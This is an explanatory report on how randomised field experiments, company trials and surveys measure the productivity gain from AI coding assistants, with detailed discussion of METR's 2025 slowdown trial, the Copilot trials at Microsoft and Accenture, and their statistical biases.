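# Measuring how much AI assistance raises productivity: field experiments and their biases

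## What AI uplift is and how an experiment measures it

AI uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI assistance raises the productivity of a person or group. A programmer who uses an AI tool to finish a full-day job in half a day has an uplift of two on that job. Researchers have estimated uplift for customer-support agents, professional writers, consultants and, above all, programmers, for whom the estimates range from large gains to a loss. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares three of these estimates. In a laboratory trial, programmers with an AI assistant finished a short assigned task 55.8% faster. In experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But when 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with the tools of early 2025, AI made their tasks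 take 19% longer. The results differ partly because the people, tasks and tools differed, and partly because of how the researchers measured productivity.

The word "uplift" implies improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". In productivity research, an uplift below one is a slowdown. AI safety researchers also use "uplift" to mean the extra capability an AI system might give someone who wants to build a weapon. Their trials work in much the same way but measure a dangerous skill instead of productivity.

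People who track the automation of AI research want to measure productivity because the next generation of AI may arrive sooner if AI makes the staff of AI companies much faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats developer productivity as an important input to AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which overall AI progress speeds up because researchers use AI to do AI research. Benchmarks do not measure developer productivity. METR's best-known benchmark measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled-human hours) that it completes half the time. METR (2026) warned in a note on the measure's limits that nobody can convert a time horizon into a research speedup without knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. For example, a model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time saves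 very little if an engineer needs seven hours to check whether it succeeded.

### The comparison nobody can observe

AI uplift compares how a person performs a task with AI to how the same person would have performed it without AI, and only one of these can be observed. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in 45 minutes with AI. The counterfactual is how long she would have taken to fix the same bug without it. She can't measure that time by fixing the bug again, because she now knows the answer, so she can only guess.

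In statistical notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923, T(1) is the time a task takes with AI and T(0) is the time it takes without. The effect of AI on that task is T(1) − T(0), but we can observe only one of the two times for any single task.

An experiment can, however, estimate the average effect of AI across many tasks. Suppose a coin flip decides, for each of 200 tasks, whether a developer may use AI. The two groups of tasks will then differ only by chance, because hard, tedious or badly documented tasks are as likely to land in one group as in the other, and so are tasks with awkward features that nobody wrote down. The average time in the no-AI group is therefore a fair estimate of how long the AI group would have taken without AI, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that researchers have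 recorded, but random assignment also guards against bias from unrecorded ones.

Without random assignment, the comparison is easily biased. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced two agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step coding tasks with little supervision. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, submitted for review) a week had 34% higher odds of trying one of the agents than engineers who had created none. Comparing users with non-users would therefore credit the agents with output that these engineers were already producing without them.

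### Groups, controls and units

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign access to AI while people do their real work. The people or tasks with access form the treatment group, and the rest form the control group.

A trial has to spell out what "without AI" means for its control group, because two flawless trials of the same AI system can get different results if their control groups had different software. The trial that found the 19% slowdown, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), banned generative AI from the control tasks but allowed search engines, some of which run on AI themselves. The Microsoft engineers had used an AI assistant inside their code editors for years, so their results describe the gain from adding agents to older AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and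 colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, one of whom pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI assistants, so every estimate is relative to some earlier tool.

Researchers must also decide whether each coin flip assigns a task, a worker or a whole team. Whatever is assigned is called the unit of randomisation.

Becker and colleagues randomised tasks. Each developer listed real pieces of work, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one. This design is efficient because every developer does tasks in both the treatment and control groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out. However, developers choose which tasks to submit knowing that AI will be forbidden on some, so they can leave out tasks they don't want to do without it. Randomising workers, so that each person has AI for everything or for nothing, eases that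 problem. But METR expects more people who dislike working without AI to decline to join such a trial, and the design detects effects less reliably for a given number of participants. Trials that randomise workers also have to distinguish the effect of offering AI to everyone in the treatment group, called the intention-to-treat effect, from the effect on compliers, the people who use AI because of the offer.

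If a developer with AI passes useful templates to a colleague in the control group, the colleague speeds up too and the measured gap shrinks. Randomising whole teams rather than individuals keeps most of this sharing inside the treatment group. It also makes the estimate less precise, because ten teams of 20 people provide much less information than 200 people who never meet. An analyst who ignores this will report far more certainty than the data justify.

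### Noise and bias

Random assignment sometimes gives one group easier tasks by chance. This noise raises the estimate in some trials and lowers it in others. Researchers express it with a confidence interval. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true average in 95% of repetitions of the trial. Becker and colleagues estimated that developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was quite uncertain. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers returning from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

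More data reduces noise, but halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many observations. It does not reduce bias, which shifts the estimate in the same direction however large the trial is. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI likely helps most on those tasks, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. Adding ten thousand tasks from developers who choose in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

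Noise can also lead to bias after a trial is over. A small trial reaches statistical significance only when its estimate happens to be large. If researchers publish the significant results and leave the others unpublished, the published estimates will be too large on average.

### Other kinds of study

**Laboratory tasks** give everyone the same assignment. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write an HTTP server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The 55.8% figure comes from this experiment. The comparison is clean, but as Becker and colleagues object, the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

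**Before-and-after comparisons** measure the same people before and after they adopt AI, so they mix the effect of AI with the effects of deadlines, holidays, practice and everything else that changed. For this reason, a measurement taken beforehand can't replace a control group.

**Staggered rollouts** give some teams a tool earlier than others, and the later teams serve as the comparison. If limited server capacity or geography sets the order, the rollout can come close to an experiment. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers such rollouts underused.

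Engineers at Microsoft chose whether and when to adopt an AI agent, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues had to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. They based this estimate for engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January 2026 on colleagues who never used one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers reran the model with a fictitious rollout in October 2025 and got −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the gap did not exist before the rollout, but it cannot rule out a gap that opened in January for other reasons, such as a product launch that kept the adopters' teams unusually busy.

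**Surveys** are cheap, and AI companies can easily run them on their own staff, but respondents have to guess how they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Surveys have generally produced higher estimates than experiments. This may be partly because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better.

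Nearly all of the field experiments, rollouts and natural experiments in this research compare having AI with not having it, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. They do not measure how much a better model adds for someone who already uses a worse one.

### Time ratios and speed multipliers

Researchers report uplift in several units that readers often confuse. The time ratio is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI, so a ratio below 1 means AI saves time. The speed multiplier is one divided by the time ratio. Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in time, which is the time ratio minus one, expressed as a percentage.

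| Change in time | Time ratio | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 4% less | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 18% less | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 55.8% less | 0.44 | 2.26 |
| 67% less | 0.33 | 3 |
| 90% less | 0.10 | 10 |

A developer whose tasks take 19% longer works at 84% of her former speed, a 16% loss. The percentage changes in time and speed differ more as the effect grows. A multiplier of 3, the median answer in METR's survey, means 67% less time, and no multiplier, however large, can cut time by more than 100%.

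"55.8% faster" can mean 55.8% less time or 55.8% more speed, and the two give different multipliers. Peng and colleagues reported a 55.8% reduction in time, which is a multiplier of 2.26. A reader who takes it as a rise in speed gets 1.56. If people complete 26% more tasks in the same working hours, the multiplier is 1.26, or about 21% less time per task, provided that the tasks have not become smaller.

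Whether AI appears to speed up work can also depend on how the results are averaged. Suppose AI halves the time of one task and doubles the time of another. The average time ratio is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25, which looks like a slowdown, but the average speed multiplier is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, which looks like a speedup. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing the logarithm of time, in which a halving and a doubling cancel out.

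A multiplier for the tasks people give to AI also differs from the multiplier for their whole job. METR (2026) estimated from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cut the time they needed for the tasks where they used it by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13, and treated this as a soft upper bound on their real uplift. If AI speeds up half of a person's original workload tenfold and doesn't change the other half, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, so the multiplier for the whole job is 1.8. Value uplift, the rise in the worth of a person's output once AI changes which tasks they choose, can differ from both.

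### Where bias enters

Randomisation prevents bias only in how the trial assigns AI access. Four other sources of bias can still distort the estimate, and not all in the same direction.

Some people in the control group use AI anyway, and some in the treatment group ignore it, which makes the groups more alike and shrinks the estimated uplift. Selection effects arise when the people or tasks in a trial differ from those it is meant to describe. They probably also shrank the estimate in METR's second trial, because it lacked the keenest AI users and the tasks best suited to AI.

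Researchers can hardly hide a chatbot from the people using it, so participants' expectations can badly distort what they report. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Expectations can also change the work itself. Control-group members who feel deprived of AI may put in less effort, which inflates its apparent benefit, while others may work harder to show they can do without it.

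The choice of outcome measure can also bias the estimate. AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, or lead developers to split one change into several pull requests, and either raises a count of output without any more work getting done. Measuring time avoids this but can understate the gain, since some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI.

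## Randomising tasks: the 2025 METR trial of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in their own projects, and a coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial found a 19% slowdown when they could use AI. The researchers published their data, instructions and robustness checks, so the trial is a good example of how a field experiment produces an estimate and where that estimate can go wrong.

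### The developers

The researchers wanted realistic work, so they recruited people who help maintain large, established projects, including scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and contributed 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes).

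Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form. The researchers narrowed them down to about 20 who had enough experience and time, and several of those dropped out early. The researchers also removed one developer who had cheated extensively on the first batch of tasks.

Developers earned $150 an hour, which gave them no incentive to hurry. Becker and colleagues considered paying bonuses for finished tasks instead, but worried that developers would then split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Because the wage was the same with and without AI, it could have caused a slowdown only if developers dawdled more on the AI tasks than on the others.

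### A task from start to finish

Each developer listed at least ten bugs, features and other jobs they already wanted to do, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Only after that did the researchers flip a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed on the task. Of the tasks developers completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

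One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing. A function that splits text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI. The fix took 24 minutes and needed no further work after review.

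On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent. The researchers supplied subscriptions and checked, in a 30-minute call, that each developer could get the agent to edit a file, accept its changes and undo them. Screen recordings of 44 AI-allowed tasks show developers mainly using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best coding models. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker told McKenzie that the condition without AI meant "development in 2019".

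The coin flip determined whether developers were allowed to use AI on a task, and they then chose whether and how to use it. In 16.4% of the 44 recordings, they never prompted a model. The estimate is therefore an intention-to-treat effect.

Developers did their tasks in any order they chose and typically recorded their screens. When they finished a task, they submitted a pull request, which another developer on the project usually reviewed. The developers logged the minutes they had actively worked before the review and the minutes they spent on corrections afterwards, and the researchers added the two. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so the researchers estimated their correction time using the average for tasks in the same condition.

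### How the researchers estimated the effect

The simplest analysis divides the average time of the AI-allowed tasks by the average time of the others. This gives a time ratio of 1.34, a 34% slowdown. But the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly bigger. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

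log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time that task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ is how steeply actual times rise with forecasts, and εᵢ is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed tasks and other tasks with the same forecast. The time ratio is exp(β), and the percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

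Including the forecast makes the estimate less noisy. Some tasks took minutes and others took hours for reasons unrelated to AI, so a few long tasks in one group could hide AI's effect. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. If the logarithms of those times are as closely correlated, including the forecast removes a little over a third of the variance, which narrows the confidence interval about as much as adding half as many tasks again.

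The forecast also can't bias the estimate, because developers made it before they knew whether they could use AI. If they had instead rated a task's difficulty after finishing it, the rating could have introduced bias, since AI might have made the task feel easier.

The small number of developers is harder to fix. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, turned the trial's data into an exercise for statistics students, and notes that the 246 tasks are repeated observations of the same 16 people. He suggests a hierarchical model, in which each developer has their own baseline speed and perhaps their own AI effect. Suppose the effect of AI on log time varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average effect over 16 developers then has a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √16 = 0.075, even if each of them completes a thousand tasks. That alone would give any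 estimate for developers in general a margin of error of roughly 15% either way.

Becker and colleagues' main interval treats the tasks as independent. They defend this choice because they assigned AI task by task and did not pick the developers at random, so the interval is best read as describing these developers' work. Clustering the standard errors by developer gave similar results. Resampling whole developers, and then tasks within each developer, gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at only 2%, a slightly wider one could include zero.

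### The result

The regression gave the 19% slowdown, with its interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
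| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The experts had a detailed description of the trial, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn $50 or more for an accurate forecast. The developers' mistake is more surprising, because they still believed AI had given them a 20% speedup after weeks of logging their own times.

AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. On the other tasks, the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. They could apparently tell which tasks suited AI better, but they overestimated how much it would help.

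Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. One of the exceptions, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder (2025). But each developer did only about 15 tasks on average, so any one person's figure is very noisy.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity and kept the 74 recordings that were complete and consistent with the reported times. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for AI output (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning it up (about 9%). Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

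### Possible explanations

A slowdown is harder to explain than a small speedup would have been, because developers did not have to use AI. A developer who knew when it helped could have used it only then and lost no time. Any explanation has to cover both why AI helped so little and why developers used it anyway.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the checks compare small subsets of the tasks, and the researchers warn against relying on any single check.

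Over-optimism is the supported explanation that best accounts for the choice to use AI. Developers who believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time had no reason to stop. The other four help to explain why it saved so little:

- **Familiarity.** The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar and on those they could do from memory. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had spared him three hours. Another said that no agent could beat him in the specialised part of the code he maintained.
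- **Size and complexity.** Developers reported that AI coped badly with big files and big changes, and sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. This evidence is mostly anecdotal.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and wrote it himself.
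- **Unwritten knowledge.** Long-standing maintainers know why an odd line of code has to stay, or where a change belongs, and much of this is written nowhere that a model could read it.

Some of the ten unclear explanations would change what the slowdown means. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If they knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, being slower was not a mistake. Others may have done more work per task because AI made extras easier to add. Developers did write more lines of code with AI, although the difference could be due to chance. But those who said their tasks had grown with AI showed less slowdown than those who said theirs had not, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

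Several developers said they overused AI because they were in an experiment, but their slowdown was not clearly different from that of people who used it normally. Poor first drafts don't seem to have added much time either. Corrections after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't say whether better prompting methods, such as generating many solutions and picking the best, would have turned the slowdown into a speedup.

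The evidence against the remaining six is stronger, because most of them make predictions that the data can contradict.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored AI | They used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, and left it unused in 16.4% of recordings of AI-allowed tasks |
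| They left hard no-AI tasks unfinished | Developers who finished all their tasks took 21% longer with AI |
| They misreported their time | On the same tasks, the length of the recordings gave a 25% slowdown and the reported times gave 24% |
| The result depended on the regression | Four other estimators also showed a slowdown |
| The models were out of date | Developers mostly used models from the frontier of the time |

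Rule-breaking would in any case have hidden part of a slowdown, because it makes the two conditions more alike.

### Too few developers?

Critics objected to the small sample and to a confidence interval that nearly includes zero. Philipp Burckhardt, who took part in the trial, defended it in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*. He pointed out that each developer's tasks with AI were compared with their own tasks without it, and argued that if AI gave a 40% speedup, a slowdown as large as the one measured would be extremely unlikely.

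The published interval supports him. It implies a standard error of about 0.08 in log time, which puts the experts' forecasts more than eight standard errors from the estimate. The forecasts would be far outside the plausible range even if the true standard error were twice as large. But zero effect is only about two standard errors from the estimate. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI did not give these developers a large speedup, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

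### Can one task affect another?

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, sees a deeper problem in the analysis's assumption that the time a task takes depends on whether that task allows AI and not on the developer's other tasks. Developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. Someone may be quicker with a new tool the eighth time they use it, or tired by the fourth task in a row. Recht doubts that such a design can give a precise estimate of the speedup.

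Carry-over of this kind biases the estimate only if it affects the two conditions differently. General tiredness affects both and mostly adds noise. But if developers saved the no-AI tasks for when they felt fresh, AI would look worse than it is. The same would happen if a developer used AI to understand an unfamiliar part of the code and then finished a related task more quickly without it. Becker and colleagues acknowledged the ordering problem. No developer reported arranging tasks this way, but the researchers could not see everyone's full working day and did not rule it out.

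Recht also objected that the regression assumes the same speedup for every developer. Random assignment limits this problem, because β still estimates the average difference in log time even when developers respond differently to AI. But exp(β) can be read as a ratio of average times only if AI does not also make times more or less variable. Recht would have preferred plain means and standard deviations. The simple ratio of means gives a larger slowdown, 34%.

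### Did they know how to use AI?

The most popular objection online was that the developers had not yet learned to work with AI. Nearly all of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before the trial.

Becker and colleagues found that developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer made little difference to the estimated slowdown. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours of using Cursor.

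The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use had a speedup of roughly 25%, which some readers took as a sign that developers benefit only after long practice. But after the paper appeared, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including his tasks reduced the speedup for the group with more than 50 hours to about zero. The trial rules out a quick learning effect, but two developers are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do.

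Testing people with more experience using AI could introduce another bias, because those who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. Their measured speedup would then grow even if they were no faster with AI than before.

Burckhardt, who had used AI tools daily for years but had little experience with Cursor, doubted that inexperience with the editor mattered much. His account fits the other explanations better. The agent was useful when he needed the syntax of jq, a command-line tool he rarely uses. It wrote one automated style check for stdlib almost perfectly on the first attempt but made no progress on another, and he kept prompting it when he should have started again or written the code himself. He conceded that he had been "a bit overeager" to use AI wherever he could. In his exit interview, he had estimated that AI sped him up by 20% to 30%.

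He also thought the trial's procedures had made AI less useful. Because he was recording his screen and timing a single task, he watched the agent work when he might otherwise have done something else. The rules let developers work on several tasks at once, but keeping separate recordings and time logs made that awkward. This could account for part of the slowdown, and it would matter far more with agents that can work alone for an hour than with those he supervised in early 2025.

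### An unusual setting and early tools

Maintainers with years of experience on a huge, old code base are close to the hardest people for AI to help, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that their result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tasks were smaller than these developers' usual work and left out activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. It is unclear which way this biases the estimate, because small, well-defined tasks are easier both for AI and for an expert working without it.

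The trial's setting is relevant to AI research, where experts also do much of the work on code they know well. But it is a poor guide to the average programmer, and the developers and projects were not varied enough to show how quickly the slowdown would shrink, or reverse, with less expert developers or smaller projects.

The 19% figure also applies only to the AI tools of early 2025. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March of that year, when agents inside code editors were new. Even then, the researchers had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working on its own could often get the core of a task from these projects right, though it left out tests or documentation or broke the project's style rules. They expected that more reliable models could soon produce a speedup in the same setting. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was helping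 developers more than it had a year earlier, although its follow-up trial could not show by how much.

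## Randomising workers: trials inside companies

A company deciding whether to buy an AI tool wants to know how much more its staff will produce once they have it. METR randomised individual tasks in its 2025 trial, but companies usually offer the tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the rest over weeks or months. The company's systems already record much of what workers produce, so participants don't have to list their tasks or time themselves, and a trial can include thousands of people.

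However, a company can choose which workers to offer an AI assistant, but it can't fully control who uses it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Microsoft began the first in September 2022 by offering Copilot to about half of a group of developers. Only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. A few developers in the control group got Copilot anyway, because they worked on related products. Statisticians call both problems non-compliance.

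### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone who was offered the AI tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used AI. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the bias that random assignment removes. The intention-to-treat effect is usually smaller than the effect of using the tool, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, because it includes people who were offered the tool but never used it.

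To work out the effect of use, we can divide workers into three types. Some would use AI with or without the offer, some would never use it, and compliers use it only if they get the offer. Random assignment puts about the same share of each type in both groups. The offer doesn't change whether the first two types use AI, so it shouldn't change their output. The whole difference in output must then come from the compliers:

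Y₁ − Y₀ = c × E

Here Y₁ is the average output of the offered group, Y₀ is the average output of the control group, c is the share of workers who are compliers, and E is the average effect of AI on them. Nobody can tell which individuals are compliers, but their share equals the difference in adoption between the two groups, A₁ − A₀, because people who would use AI anyway add equally to both. The effect on compliers is therefore the difference in output divided by the difference in adoption:

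E = (Y₁ − Y₀) ÷ (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose 60% of the offered group and 10% of the control group use AI. The offered group averages 10.5 pull requests a month and the control group averages 10, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.5 pull requests, or 5%. The whole difference comes from the compliers, the 50% of workers who use AI only if offered it. AI therefore added one pull request a month per complier, which is 10% of the control group's average.

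That 10% is the rise in the compliers' own output only if their output without AI would have been average. If they would have completed eight pull requests without AI, one more is a 12.5% gain. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of an AI sales agent on shopping and booking websites, similarly divides the percentage rise in revenue by the share of visitors who engaged with the agent, but warns that the result does not identify the percentage effect on those visitors.

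The formula also requires that the offer affects output only by getting people to use AI. If an invitation comes with training that makes people better at their jobs in other ways, the estimated effect of AI will include that improvement. Dividing by the adoption gap magnifies this error, so an invitation that directly raises output by 1% adds two percentage points to the estimated complier effect when the gap is 50 points, and ten when it is 10. We also have to assume that nobody avoids AI because of the offer, and that one worker's access doesn't change another's output.

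Even when these assumptions hold, the complier effect describes only people who used the tool because it was offered to them. They may be the people with the most to gain, or just those who read company emails more closely. The intention-to-treat effect is more useful to a manager deciding whether to offer a tool without requiring its use. The complier effect is a better guide to what happens once most people use the tool, if later users benefit as much as the compliers did.

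### Low adoption and statistical power

Dividing by the adoption gap also magnifies the margin of error. Suppose the 5% difference in the example has a margin of four points either way. With an adoption gap of 50 points, the complier effect is 10% with a margin of eight points. If the gap were only 10 points, the margin would be 40 points, and narrowing it to eight would take about 25 times as many workers.

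In the first 29 weeks of Microsoft's trial, developers who were offered the AI assistant completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, with a standard error of 3.8 points (a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction). The estimated effect for compliers, the developers who used the assistant because they were offered it, was 22%, with a standard error of 22 points. Together, the two estimates imply that adoption was on average about 18 points higher in the group offered the assistant than in the control group. The larger estimate is no stronger as evidence, because both are about one standard error from zero.

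A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. On its own, this part of the Microsoft trial could reliably detect an effect on compliers only if the effect was above roughly 60%.

### Three trials with 4,867 developers

Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer ran their trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, then shared the data with Cui and colleagues. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed but could not carry out a task by itself, so the results apply to tools that are now several generations old.

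At Microsoft, two reminder emails in February 2023 raised sign-ups to 42.5% of the offered group within two weeks. But interest in AI had grown since ChatGPT's release, and developers in the control group began asking for Copilot, so Microsoft gave it to them in April, earlier than planned. Accenture also trained its treatment group and asked managers to encourage them to use Copilot, and more than 60% adopted it. The manufacturer invited all its teams in random order within about six weeks, so there was only a short period in which some teams had access and others didn't.

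The researchers counted pull requests as completed tasks, although a pull request is an imperfect measure of output. Their estimates are for compliers.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | Jul to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Unit of randomisation | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
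| Change in pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error, in points | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| 95% interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |
| Weight in the pooled estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The pooled estimate is a 26% increase, with an interval from 6% to 46%. More precise trials get more weight, so Microsoft's trial accounts for almost two thirds of the total weight. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers, but its trial has little influence because its comparison was short.

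The intervals are wide partly because developers' output is uneven. At Microsoft, developers completed a pull request in only 37% of the weeks in the data, and at Accenture in 13%. With intervals this wide, chance alone could easily produce the differences between firms in the table. Cui and colleagues also suggest reasons the effect might differ. Accenture's developers probably use more niche programming languages, for example, and some may have adopted Copilot just to please their managers.

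Cui and colleagues gave more weight to periods with a large adoption gap, such as March 2023 at Microsoft, which raised the pooled estimate. This weighting improves precision, but if Copilot's effect changed over time, it also pulls the estimate towards the effect in those periods. Without it, the pooled estimate is 19% with a standard error of 15 points, which is compatible with no effect.

The main estimate also leaves out an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot lowered pull requests by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. The researchers had good reason to exclude the trial, since several months of records showing who in the control group used Copilot were missing. Including it lowers the pooled estimate to 21%.

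Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random assignment, by comparing how output changed among developers who had adopted Copilot and those who hadn't yet. The pooled estimate was 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This is more precise than the randomised estimate but less trustworthy, because developers chose when to start using Copilot. The method gave a much lower figure than the randomised comparison at Microsoft (8% against 27%) and a much higher one at Accenture (53% against 18%), so there is no obvious way to correct for the bias, although noise may explain some of the disagreement.

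The trials are reasonable evidence that early Copilot helped developers who took it up, but they can't distinguish a 10% gain from a 40% gain.

Microsoft's data also suggest that newer staff gained more. Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among developers with below-median tenure and by 13% among the rest. The increase was 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. Newer staff were also more likely to adopt Copilot (82% against 72% by the end of the data), so an intention-to-treat comparison of the two groups reflects differences in adoption as well as in benefit.

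### Assigned tasks in the laboratory and at Google

The 26% increase in output is equivalent to about 21% less time per task, a much smaller reduction than the 55.8% found in the laboratory. In that experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 95 freelancers attempted the HTTP server task in 2022, and 35 in each group finished. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 21% to 89%. The researchers paid them more for finishing sooner, from $20 to $160.

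Laboratory and field results would differ even if Copilot sped up coding equally in both, because developers also spend time in meetings, reviewing other people's work and planning. If a developer writes code for 40% of the week and AI cuts that time by 55.8%, the week's work takes 22% less time.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tried to make the assigned task more realistic. In the summer of 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to unfamiliar code, starting from ten files with 474 lines. The task involved searching the company's code, editing several kinds of file and passing tests. Half of the engineers turned on three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from instructions. The other half turned them off.

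Everyone completed the same training before random assignment, so training can't explain a difference between the groups. Engineers averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is not quite statistically significant, although a simpler comparison was.

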